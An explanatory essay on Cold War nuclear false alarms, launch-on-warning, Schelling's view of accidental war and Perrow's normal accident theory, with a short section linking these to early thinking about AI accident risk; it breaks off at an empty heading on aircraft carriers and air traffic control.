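# Nuclear Near-Misses, Organizational Accidents and the Early Study of AI Accident Risk

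## What are accidents, near-misses and false alarms in a nuclear warning system?

Nuclear near-misses are events in which nuclear weapons, or the people and machines that control them, could have caused serious harm but did not. In some, warning computers reported attacks that were not happening; in others, aircraft crashed with bombs aboard. From the 1960s on, engineers, political scientists and sociologists studied such events, partly to make the weapons safer and partly to find out whether any organization can run a dangerous technology for decades without disaster. People writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) later used some of their explanations. Most of the public evidence is American. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, has noted that Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented.

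### From rocket flame to presidential decision

The people who run a nuclear arsenal must meet two competing demands, which *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as an "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always fire when the president orders it, and must never fire or explode by accident or without that order. A warning system serves the "always" half. It is meant to ensure that someone can respond before a surprise attack destroys the weapons or the leaders.

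The first sign of an attack is the heat of a rocket motor, which infrared sensors on satellites detect soon after launch. Computers then compare its signature with those of earlier launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes this sequence and reports the two U.S. senators' investigation of a run of false alarms. Ground radars then track the missile itself. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and the American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain can detect it within 15, according to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* by the computer scientist Alan Borning (1987). Missiles from submarines leave less time. *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (Carter, 1985), written for a general audience by the physicist Ashton Carter, later U.S. secretary of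 defense, puts the flight of one fired from just off the coast at 10 minutes or less.

Most of the data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, whose computers analyze them and send the results to other command posts. In 1980 the satellites and the coastal radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to those posts, so duty officers could check NORAD's results against the sensor data. When something looked threatening or just unusual, the officers conferred in up to three stages.

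The lowest stage, the missile display conference, was routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 held from January 1979 through June 1980 on harmless events or changes to the sensors, and another 147, nearly two a week, on detections of possible threats to North America. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and let commanders start protecting their forces, such as by readying aircraft for takeoff. Hart and Goldwater listed four of these in 1979 and 1980. The missile attack conference, which would bring in the president, had never met.

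There were so many lowest-level conferences because the designers chose to make the detectors sensitive. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat much as a rocket does, so detectors set to catch every launch will also respond to some of them. Setting the detectors to ignore such heat would risk missing a missile, so the designers accepted many false indications and relied on people at higher levels to reject them.

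The hardware has changed since then, but the order of events is much the same. The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, and neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises U.S. lawmakers, the president would hear an assessment and a set of options from military leaders, choose one, and prove his or her identity with a code.

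The research institute RAND estimated in 1975, in a document the National Security Archive has since published, that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision to launch. If radar confirms an attack 15 minutes into the incoming missiles' 30-minute flight, and the Minutemen need seven minutes to get clear, about eight minutes remain for everything else, including the president's decision. This calculation is rough, but it agrees with analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service, who give the president less than 10 minutes.

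### Why two kinds of sensor

American practice requires sensors of two different types to confirm a warning, a rule called dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes it as drawing on two independent sources that use "different physical principles", such as radar and infrared. The second sensor can therefore expose a false alarm from the first, as when a patch of heat fools a satellite but radar finds nothing to track.

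Requiring two types of sensor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that each type falsely showed an attack in one hour out of every thousand. Either one alone would raise about nine false alarms a year. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same hour once in a million hours, or roughly once in 114 years.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree is a safeguard that depends on the sensors being independent. Two sensors that share a computer or a communications link can both fail from a single cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Borning thought simultaneous false alerts from both systems very unlikely under normal circumstances, but doubted that the builders of a system this complex could be sure their assumptions about independence were right. Waiting for the radars to confirm an attack also uses up about half the flight time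 of an intercontinental missile, which creates pressure to do without them. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed launching some 50 missiles on the evidence of several infrared satellites, without radar. Extra satellites protect against the failure of one satellite, but much less against something that looks like a rocket to all of them. Borning objected to the scheme partly because it gave up the second kind of sensor.

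### Launch-on-warning

Garwin's proposal was a form of launch-on-warning, which means firing missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and retaliate once its reality is beyond doubt. (Some writers reserve the phrase "launch under attack" for a launch on firmer evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the two terms the same definition during the Cold War.)

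The case for launch-on-warning rests on the vulnerability of missile silos, which cannot move. As missiles grew more accurate, each side feared that the other could destroy its silos in a single attack. If a country could launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos. Harold Brown, who later backed the option as secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that it would make an attack on the silos look risky and unattractive. Ambiguity about whether a country would launch on warning was also part of the appeal. President Reagan signed a directive stating that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch-on-warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

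Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that critics inside the government opposed the policy for several reasons, and that the objection about false alarms dates back to the first intercontinental missiles. A planning study from that time noted that commanders can recall a bomber but not a missile. In 1979 William Odom, on the White House national security staff, wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough", and added that the American missiles would be striking empty silos. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis.

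It is harder to establish whether the United States depended on launch-on-warning. Officials called it one option among several. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, testified that the forces were "operationally geared" for it whatever the stated doctrine, because commanders had little confidence that they could absorb an attack and still respond. The difference matters less for the risk of error than it seems, since a president who has the option may launch on a false warning.

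Vladimir Putin's statements in 2018 strongly suggest that Russia still has a posture of this kind. China is building an "early-warning counterstrike" capability, which the Indian newspaper The Tribune likened to launch on warning in its account of a Pentagon report. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that, according to the same report, China's satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center in three to four minutes.

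### Four dangers, and the meaning of a near-miss

People use "nuclear accident" for several different things. An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered, perhaps caused by a fire or a crash. An unauthorized launch is a deliberate act by someone who has no authority to order it. A false alarm is a warning of an attack or hazard that does not exist, and by itself it hurts nobody. The most serious possibility is a war begun on false information, in which legitimate leaders believe they are under attack and give a valid order, which their forces carry out.

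In that last case every lock and code works as designed, but none can protect against a leader who sends a real launch order by mistake. Garwin's defense of his scheme shows how easily an analyst can miss this. He calculated the chance that random electrical noise would imitate a coded launch order, and found that even 1,000 stray signals a minute would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the calculation but called it most misleading, because it left out all the other things that might go wrong.

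A near-miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but was stopped by design, judgment or chance. Most false alarms can't usefully be called near-misses, since officers routinely dealt with thousands of odd readings. The line between the two is a matter of judgment, and informed people have drawn it differently for the same events. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' errors. Carter and Borning agreed with them about the danger at the time, but both warned that a similar fault in a tense period could be worse. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were more alarmed. They wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO testified in 1985 that American forces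 had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The two verdicts are less contradictory than they sound, because a country can be near a crisis, with bomber crews starting their engines, and still be several decisions away from a war. The disagreement is over how much comfort to take from those remaining decisions.

### Schelling: accidents and decisions

The economist Thomas Schelling had put decisions at the center of the problem twenty years earlier. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) began with novels, among them Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* and Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, because novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start. People could easily imagine a meteor on a radar screen or a deranged officer, but had much more trouble tracing how either would lead to a general war. Schelling thought the usual accounts left out a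 step: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." Since an accident can trigger a decision, the remedy is both to prevent accidents and to constrain what people decide when one happens.

A false alarm is more dangerous when striking first brings an enormous advantage and each side knows that the other knows it. Waiting then becomes frightening, and a leader might start a war to avoid a worse one. If neither side gains by firing an hour sooner, both can wait for better evidence and the false alarm passes.

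Algebra makes the structure plainer, though this algebra is not Schelling's. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, L the extra loss from waiting if it is real, and M the loss from launching if it is false. Launching looks better than waiting when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × M, which means p is greater than M / (L + M). If the two losses are equal, a leader need only think an attack more likely than not. If submarines and hardened silos reduce L to a ninth of M, the leader has to be more than 90 percent sure. The probability also depends on the rival's weapons. A rival with vulnerable weapons has more reason to strike early, which makes any warning about that rival more believable.

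Schelling argued that keeping armed bombers in the air might well cause more crashes yet make war less likely, because a country with part of its force safely aloft need not react in haste. A system can therefore be accident-prone without being "accidental-war-prone". He added that better warning competes for money with weapons that can survive an attack without warning, and that such weapons also reassure the opponent. Even disarmament could make war more likely if it left a country with too small a force to risk waiting.

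The argument is weakest in assuming that there will be a distinct moment of decision. Borning worried about a more gradual process, in which each side's precautions alarm the other and prompt further precautions, with each step defensible when it is taken. Schelling saw part of this and asked how two countries on full alert could stand down together. Automation threatens the argument more directly. Garwin's scheme fixed the whole response in advance and left leaders only to judge whether a massive attack was under way. The more of the response a machine carries out unprompted, the less opportunity people have to stop an accident from becoming a war. American policy now tries to preserve that opportunity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing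 a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise does not ensure that this person will have the time or independent information they would need.

### Learned systems

The computers in these warning systems followed rules that programmers had written. A learned system instead gets its behavior from training on data or rewards. Its core is a model, usually a large network of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes those strengths so that the model does better on an objective, such as predicting the next word in a text or earning a reward for a correct answer. Developers choose the data and the objective, but they do not write the resulting behavior line by line. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. A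 complete AI system adds other parts to the model, such as an interface or a filter for harmful content. An agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal. It may plan, browse the web, write and run programs, and use the results to choose its next action.

People thinking about the dangers of AI had several reasons to look at the nuclear record. The stakes were as high as any technology had presented, and people might have to decide within minutes, relying on computers they could not do without. Borning warned in 1987 that automatic systems, including the AI of the time, typically gave no sign when a situation had gone beyond their limits. Time can also be short with AI agents, and Bengio and colleagues observe that systems acting on their own make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Evidence about nuclear war was also limited. Engineers usually learn from past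 failures, but no two countries have ever fought each other with nuclear weapons, and Carter pointed out that leaders in such a war would have to rely largely on preconceived notions. Investigators mostly had to study false alarms and accidents in which bombs fell or burned but did not go off.

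## How did nuclear warning systems mistake harmless events for attacks?

In the false alarms of 1960, 1983 and 1995, sensors detected something real, and a computer or a radar crew mistook it for missiles. In 1979 and 1980, the sensors detected nothing unusual, but warning computers displayed an attack. A Senate investigation and declassified memoranda cover the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, while most of what outsiders know about the Soviet alarm of 1983 comes from the officer who handled it.

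### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On October 5, 1960, NORAD received a report of a Soviet missile attack when the moon rose into the beams of a new American radar at Thule, Greenland. The system rated the attack as 99.9 percent certain, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015).

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. A pulse returns from a missile 3,000 miles away in about three-hundredths of a second, but from the moon in about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and timing alone can't show which pulse produced the echo, so a very distant object can look like a near one. *BMEWS*, a recollection by a veteran of the radar network, describes a remedy that fits this explanation. When the moon was due to rise in the radar's field of view, a device called the Moon Gater shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half, so the receiver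 had already moved to another frequency when the moon's echo arrived.

Accounts of the night differ on almost everything else. Borning wrote of a massive attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles, while *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a newspaper story published more than a year later, mentions only one. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on the runways. The veteran recalled that the angles and speeds of the echoes did not match those of real missiles. He also recalled that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters, stayed locked for hours, which can't be right because the headquarters opened several years later.

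In popular versions, including Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, NORAD's deputy commander, Roy Slemon, called off the alert because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Khrushchev was there, but firmer evidence comes from a once-secret government history in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary. That history supports the story of the moon echoes, and the Archive adds only that people quickly realized the report was false.

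### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass attack. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president. The missiles were part of a simulation that NORAD was using to test its new computer system, and the simulation had somehow reached the live warning display.

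The sensors exposed the error. Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, explained how in a report to President Jimmy Carter, filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Because SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, their officers noticed within a minute that the picture did not hold together. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, yet the radars were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning in less than six minutes. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes before NORAD expressed confidence that no attack was under way.)

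Brown also told the president that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. This conflicts with a New York Times report, cited by Gulf News, that missile bases went on "low level alert". Brown had access to the commands involved and was writing within two weeks of the event, but he was also defending the department's performance.

Declassified records leave the cause of the NORAD false alarm less certain than the usual explanation, which is that somebody loaded the wrong tape. Borning (1987) repeated a version of that explanation, in which a technician fed a test tape into a computer that was mistakenly connected to the live system. After four months of investigation, however, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both" (Hartinger,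 1980). The records also show that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer on which to run such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, according to Hart and Goldwater, a separate test facility received approvals in less than two months that would normally have taken 12 to 18.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter that the alert had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, a White House aide, dismissed the complaint in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* as the opening of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Washington could hardly fault Moscow for worrying. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had grown complacent about them.

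### A faulty chip, 1980

Seven months later NORAD's equipment produced another false attack warning, this time with no simulation running. The fault was in a small computer that put NORAD's results into messages and sent them to the other command posts. It constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning and differed only in having zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

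When a chip in this computer failed, the computer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. A field that should have contained 000 might contain 002 or 200, and different command posts received different numbers. (Borning wrote that the field was filled with random digits, but according to Hart and Goldwater, and to Brown's memoranda, the errors were 2s in random places.) NORAD's own display got its information by another route and looked normal, so nobody there could see what the computer was sending out.

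A standard error check could have caught the fault. The sending computer performs a calculation on the digits of a message and attaches the result, and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. In a very simple version, the attached number is the sum of the digits. A message of 000 carries a 0, and if it arrives as 200 with the 0 still attached, the receiver rejects it. The check works only if the sender's calculation comes before the point where the fault enters. Borning called it a grave oversight to send critical data without any such check.

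At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, two submarine-launched missiles appeared on the screens at SAC. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which reported no sign of an attack, but within two minutes SAC had ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. According to Borning, these included about 100 B-52 crews. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Brown to President Carter, reports that SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first false display. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screens began to show 200 missiles, followed by 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

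By then nobody at the command posts believed the displays, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing and the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack. Precautions continued anyway. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), President Carter's national security adviser, circulated two days later, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for takeoff before an officer at the Pentagon told the crew to hold. The Pacific Command's command plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

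Borning wrote that the alert ended after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but Brown's memorandum *False Missile Alerts* (1980), written on June 13, states that SAC ended its alert about 33 minutes after the first false display. The two figures probably measure different things, since the memorandum also states that the right people recognized the data as false within two or three minutes. They needed far longer to work out what was happening and stand the crews down.

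NORAD left the equipment running in the same configuration, hoping to see the error again, and the error recurred on June 6. A program that engineers had installed to block false data did not stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. The declassified memorandum also revealed an episode on May 28 that the public had not known about, in which a false display lasted six seconds and nobody took any action.

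Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, but in July Brown wrote to President Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

The best-known story about the 1979 alarm comes from Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, who may have combined it with the June alarm. Gates was retelling what he had heard from Brzezinski. In his account, Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from waking the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, but other details fit the June 3 alarm. That alarm came in the middle of the night, and its fault scattered 2s through a message, which would readily produce a number like 2,200. Odom also listened to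 that night's conference call and described it as "eerie".

The repairs addressed the design as well as the chip. NORAD changed the line-checking messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, added error checks, and gave its own officers a display of what they were sending to others. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

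Hart and Goldwater also found that management of the warning system was divided among four Air Force commands, although they had no evidence that this had contributed to the false alarms. The military bought the system's computers under the same rules as payroll computers, so an upgrade typically took five to seven years. The system in use in 1980 was conceived in 1968 but entered service only in 1979. The senators wanted one commander to manage the equipment, but wanted the people who judged whether an attack was under way to remain separate from those who would respond to it.

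They also asked whether the controllers on the night of June 3 would have recognized a real attack if it had come just after the false one. The controllers had been good at rejecting false data, but an "air of confusion" followed.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms, 1983 and 1995

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command center near Moscow, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds hit the satellite's sensors at an angle that made it look like rocket flames.

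Petrov later gave several reasons for the decision. He thought an American first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new and he did not trust it, and the ground radars showed nothing. The last reason was weaker than it sounds, because missiles from the United States would not have come within radar range for some minutes. Petrov also admitted that he had been far from certain.

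Petrov had no power to launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, his report would have gone up the chain of command, and nobody outside that chain can reconstruct how it would probably have responded. The story became public only in the 1990s and depends heavily on Petrov's own interviews. No published Soviet record of the night is as full as the American memoranda on the 1980 false alarms.

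The political setting is better documented. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a Western first strike since 1981. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that fear of war had reached the Politburo and the General Staff by the fall of 1983. A 1990 American intelligence review, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger" that year.

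In the Norwegian case, relations were much calmer, but the warning seems to have gone higher up the chain of command. On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket off Norway's coast, and on Russian radars it looked like the first phase of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated Russia's mobile nuclear command system in response, according to the Arms Control Association. Norway had notified Russia of the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm ended as they tracked the rocket and saw that it was not heading for Russia. Yeltsin's statement is good evidence that the warning reached him, but little evidence of whether he or the generals ever believed Russia was under attack.

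### The same alarm in a quiet year and in a crisis

How worrying an alarm should be depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine that likelihood with the evidence from the alarm. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications faults sent out false information two or three times a year. The following numbers are only an illustration, but their false alarm rate is similar.

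Suppose that a warning system raises two false alarms a year, that it never misses a real attack, and that the chance of an attack in an ordinary year is 1 in 1,000. The probability that a given alarm is real is the rate of real alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

0.001 / (0.001 + 2) ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05 percent.

Only about one alarm in 2,000 would be genuine. Now take a week of crisis in which the chance of an attack is 10 percent. Two false alarms a year come to about 0.038 a week, and the chance that there is no attack that week is 0.9. The probability that an alarm is real becomes

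0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.038) ≈ 0.74, or about 74 percent.

Although the equipment and display are the same in both cases, an officer who reasons correctly will dismiss one alarm and probably believe the other. If launching by mistake and failing to launch in time were equally bad, the threshold set out earlier for Schelling's argument would be 50 percent, and the probability that the crisis alarm is real would exceed it. The result depends heavily on the assumed danger. With a 1 percent chance of attack that week, that probability falls to about 21 percent.

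A second sensor changes the probability again. If the radars would miss only one real attack in a hundred, and they detect nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 74 percent to about 3 percent. This calculation supports waiting for the radars, but it assumes that whatever caused the first sensor's error did not also affect them.

The simple version of the calculation also assumes a steady rate of false alarms, but a crisis may raise it. Forces move, crews watch for anything unusual, and unrelated reports begin to look connected. Borning retold an example from the night of November 5, 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's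 president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, then a single all-out nuclear strike against the Soviets. More false alarms make each alarm less believable, provided that people know the rate has risen. In 1956 the commanders had no way of knowing that all four reports would turn out to be harmless.

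### How close did these alarms come to war?

Borning thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. The procedures relied on human judgment and left people enough time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning. Officials made similar arguments. Bartholomew's *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (1980), a State Department memorandum, compared the NORAD computer, which played no direct part in the decision to retaliate, to a burglar alarm. Brown advised President Carter to tell questioners there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

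Others give more credit to luck. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan said that a Soviet missile test at the same hour, or a serious confrontation with Moscow, might have made officers more nervous and led them to launch bombers or do something worse. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that errors are common enough that several may someday coincide and convince the people in charge that an attack is real.

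Borning has the stronger argument about the American alarms themselves. The simulated attack of 1979 was meant to look real, but officers found the contradictions within a minute. Their success was not luck, because the system's designers had given them a direct view of the sensors. Luck helped somewhat in 1980, when the chip produced numbers too erratic to resemble an attack, but the sensors detected nothing and would have exposed more plausible numbers too. Petrov had much less information, and his alarm came in a year when Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an attack. The case for luck is strongest for his alarm, although the evidence there is also the thinnest.

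But neither side can settle the larger question by noting that no war followed. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year of a 40-year Cold War, the probability of avoiding one throughout would still have been about 67 percent. Forty years without such a war would therefore be unsurprising whether the annual risk was negligible or 1 percent.

The declassified records also show that Brown was less confident in private than the public statements suggested. After the 1979 alarm, Brown told the president that the events were reassuring overall. But in a June 1980 memorandum, Brown wrote that the new failures "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and called the situation very serious. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one, and recommended making repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Brown still believed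 that human safeguards would prevent an attack based on false information.

Odom drew a different conclusion, perhaps partly because of an earlier false alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On October 3, 1979, the Pentagon woke him with news of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. A radar had actually picked up a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written after the alarms of June 1980, Odom asked for an investigation that Brown's department would not control. He also wanted the United States to be able to absorb even a very large attack and respond when the president chose, instead of within the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide.

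## Can organizations run dangerous technologies without disaster?

After the false alarms of 1980, Brown still expected people to catch the warning computers' mistakes. Over the next decade, social scientists debated whether any organization could keep doing that indefinitely. In a 1984 book, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organizations that did dangerous work every day and almost never had a disaster.

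### Perrow's theory

Perrow used the terms "normal accident" and "system accident" for an accident that the way a system's parts fit together makes inevitable in the end. Such an accident may be normal in this sense and still be very rare. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," Perrow wrote in the updated edition of *Normal Accidents* (1999).

The argument starts from small failures, such as broken equipment, operator slips and faulty procedures. Engineers add backups and alarms, which handle nearly all of these failures when they happen one at a time. Occasionally, two or more failures happen together and interact in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow called a system's potential for such surprises its interactive complexity. Designers cannot check every combination in advance. A hypothetical plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three.

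Parts can also affect each other just by being close together. Perrow described a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to fall where a tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The designers had not connected the tank to the engine room. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil.

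People can often recover from a surprise like this if they have time to work out what is happening, but in a tightly coupled system they don't have that time. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists the signs of tight coupling: the process cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, only one method works, there is little slack in supplies or staff, and the only backups are those the designers provided. In a loosely coupled system, people can stop, improvise or find a substitute.

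Because a system can have either property without the other, Perrow placed technologies on a chart with four quarters. These are some of the examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms |

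A dam failure can kill thousands of people, but engineers can understand it even if they can't stop it. A university produces unexpected interactions all the time, but a dean can reverse a bad decision a week later. Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow classed the production of F-16 fighter planes as linear, for example. A technology's position can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules kept aircraft farther apart and on narrow routes.

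Some technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled could kill hundreds of people at once. Perrow thought that society should abandon the worst of these, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. He wrote a paper on the plant's organization for the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and then the article *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

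The plant had two loops of water. The first carried heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where it boiled water in the second loop to drive the turbine. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the President's Commission, describes the sequence almost second by second. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second loop stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that controlled a purifying machine. The turbine shut down. The water around the core grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive material left in the fuel still gave off about 6 percent as much heat as the reactor had produced before the shutdown, so the core needed cooling.

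Up to this point the reactor was responding as its designers intended, but other failures were already present. An operator saw that the emergency pumps were running, but a valve in each emergency line was shut, so no water reached the steam generators. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were shut. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Then the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds, stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light showed that the electric power holding it open had gone off.

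According to *Book Review*, written for a university course, Perrow counted four failures: the loss of the pumps, the shut valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. He thought the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

Water was now escaping from the reactor, and no instrument showed whether the core was still covered. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that such an instrument seemed unnecessary because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged by the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank with a cushion of steam at the top. When water in the core began to boil, the steam pushed other water up into this tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

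Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressurizer fill up, because pressure is hard to control when it is full. Two minutes into the accident, pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator turned one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission judged that if the operators had left these pumps on, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience to the company.

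A hundred alarms went off within minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The leak continued until 6:22 a.m., when someone closed a backup valve. Perrow credited the idea to someone who had just arrived, but the commission heard conflicting testimony about whose idea it was. More than half of the core melted. The building around the reactor held, and the small amount of radiation that escaped had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

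The commission put much of the blame on the operators' training. Perrow blamed the system, because the operators had done what they were trained to do and the designers had never imagined this combination of events. These explanations are compatible, since instructors cannot prepare people for a combination nobody has imagined.

The accident is weaker evidence that such failures are inevitable. Water had leaked into the same air lines at least twice before, and the company had not fixed the problem. The pipe below the relief valve was also far too hot, a sign that the valve was open, but the operators discounted the reading because a leaking valve had kept the pipe hot for some time. Perrow acknowledged that the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He thought an accident would have happened eventually even if the company had tried harder, but an accident at a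 careless company can't establish that.

### Why Perrow distrusted extra safeguards

Perrow objected to the usual practice of adding another safety device after an accident, because the device is one more part that can interact with the others. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, melting part of the core. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system also helped cause the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

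Perrow also relied on an article by E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, about common-mode failures. Hagen blamed these failures on complexity, which engineers had often added to prevent them.

A simple calculation, which is not Perrow's, shows how little a further backup may achieve. Suppose that a valve fails on 1 percent of the occasions when the plant needs it, and that a tenth of those failures come from a cause that would disable every valve of the same kind, such as a mistake in maintenance. With two valves, the chance that both fail is

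0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 in 900, instead of the 1 in 10,000 that an engineer would expect if the failures were independent. A third valve improves this only to about 1 in 1,000, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. In return for that small gain, the plant has another valve to maintain, with its own lights and alarms.

Perrow saw a second problem in deciding who should be in charge. In a tightly coupled system a failure spreads fast, and only people at the top can see the whole system, so they need to control the response. But in a complex system only the people close to the equipment are likely to make sense of several small failures, so they need the freedom to act. A plant that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both arrangements, and Perrow doubted that an organization could have both at once.

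### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

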